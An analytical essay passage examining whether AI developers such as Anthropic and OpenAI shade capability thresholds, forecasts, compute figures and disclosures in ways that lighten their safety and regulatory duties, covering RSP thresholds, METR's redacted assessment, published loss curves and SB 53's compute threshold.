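In 2024 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, required full safety testing once a model's "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, reached four times that of the last model tested. That June, Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than its previous best model but had not reached the fourfold threshold. Anthropic tested it anyway, so the company gained little from judging the model to be below the threshold.

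Outsiders couldn't check that judgement because Anthropic hadn't explained its calculation in detail. Many assumed the calculation relied mainly on predicted pretraining loss. If so, it would have missed most of the improvement that followed, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss while their capability scores rose by ten points.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. The company hadn't established that the model could give substantial help to people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but couldn't rule it out. The safeguards included stronger protection for the model's weights and filters on what users could ask. About a week earlier, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders.

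Nine months apart, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a model the higher rating without being sure it was correct, and each interpreted or revised the resulting duty in a way that made it easier to meet. If other developers do the same, a regulator who checks only the ratings will miss much of what they do to lighten their duties. DTE Energy similarly forecast a high total for its Monroe plant and interpreted what counted in its own favour.

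Some of Anthropic's thresholds concern AI's ability to do AI research, which is harder to test than knowledge of weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the company relied partly on a survey of its own staff, in which no respondent thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. The staff knew the model better than outsiders did, but a different answer would have required their employer to adopt stronger safeguards. Many also owned shares that would gain value if people believed Claude was close to automating research. These interests conflict, so it is hard to say which way they would push an answer overall.

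The definition of progress leaves further room for judgement. In a comment about Anthropic's estimates on Redwood Research's blog, a reader objected to measuring the share of work that AI does, because AI changes which work a company takes on. If AI did 60% of a company's tasks, but most of those were minor jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, research might be only 10% faster. The company could accurately report whichever figure suited its audience.

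METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators had extensive access to the company and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

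The redactions could equally reflect a fear of rivals, as emphasised in the audience view, or a wish to hide awkward facts. The second explanation is less likely because the agreement didn't let Anthropic stop METR from giving its overall conclusion. Even so, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

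### Warnings that came early

Developers have also announced in advance that their models would reach a dangerous level. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, as its first model at that level. In the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI predicted that its models would reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". It gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating less than three months later.

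These are real capability forecasts. Both were high and soon came true, so they are the best evidence against the view that developers generally understate their forecasts. But OpenAI decided what to forecast and when the forecast had come true, and it gave the cybersecurity rating without definitive evidence, so the outcome wasn't an independent test. The phrase "near future" also has no date, so a signed error can't be calculated.

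The forecasts themselves also triggered no obligations. OpenAI's safeguards applied once it rated a model High, and a warning some months earlier gave it time to prepare them. Such warnings also let a developer signal to customers and investors that its next model will be strong, and to officials that the company is responsible. OpenAI's warnings can't show whether it would predict as freely if predicting a High rating meant postponing a training run.

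The precautionary ratings are evidence against understatement, but here too it is unclear whether the developers' motive was caution or advertising. The ratings led to filters that use computing power and sometimes block legitimate customers, such as biologists and security researchers. But neither rating seems to have prevented a launch, and both may have made the models sound more impressive.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up at least several weeks of sales from a finished model, which is hard to explain as advertising. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept delay for safety, but poor evidence about how it forecasts capabilities, because the company was responding to a problem that tests had found in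 an existing model's behavior.

### Publishing loss curves

In November 2026, OpenAI published an article disclosing its pretraining losses, although competitors could use them to see where it stood. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the article the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow, according to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, which reprints the reactions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company and added that Anthropic had shared less. The blog also called on Anthropic to publish its own figures. Anthropic did so on 4 December, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind".

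Calvin suspected, without inside information, that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contained the same kind of figures. If he was right, Anthropic released in December what it had withheld a month earlier, after OpenAI had published first. That would be good evidence for the audience view, because once OpenAI had published, Anthropic looked less open than its competitor if it stayed silent, and it probably had less to lose by revealing the figures.

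The curves don't indicate whether the companies are understating or overstating progress. They show fast progress, which pleases investors, and OpenAI published its curve in the same month that Anthropic sold shares to the public. They also support both companies' calls for an industry slowdown, which might bring new duties. No rule yet depends on the figures, so neither company could avoid a duty by changing them.

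### Training compute below the legal threshold

Kaplan also disclosed in his article that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that an Anthropic employee later confirmed that the figure includes post-training. Another commenter there pointed out that the statement covers only most of the models, and that the largest, such as Claude Mythos, may well have used more.

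The number matters because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Several of the strongest models in the world may therefore fall outside the definition, and their developers wouldn't have to publish the reports that the law requires for each frontier model. Anthropic seems to have gained little from this, because a developer that has trained even one larger model still has to follow the rest of the law, and Anthropic publishes safety reports on its smaller models anyway.

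Kaplan's remark that many runs used considerably less than the ceiling suggests there was no bunching, although a ceiling that exactly matches the legal threshold might suggest there was. Nobody can check without a figure for each model. A low figure pleases several audiences, as with the low cost that DeepSeek reported for V3, so we can't tell from the statement which audience, if any, Anthropic had in mind.

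The direction of the outside errors is more useful. People with no stake in the answer overestimated Anthropic's compute and underestimated AI capabilities. Underestimating how fast training methods were improving would lead to both errors. Suppose a model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train but performs as well as one trained by older methods with 1.5 × 10²⁶. An outsider who estimated its training compute from its performance would wrongly conclude that it had crossed the threshold.

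This weakens the proposal by Erben and colleagues to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. By that test, several Claude models would have looked like cases of underreporting in 2026, even if Anthropic had reported every operation. A regulator would have to examine the company's computing records to find out whether it had.
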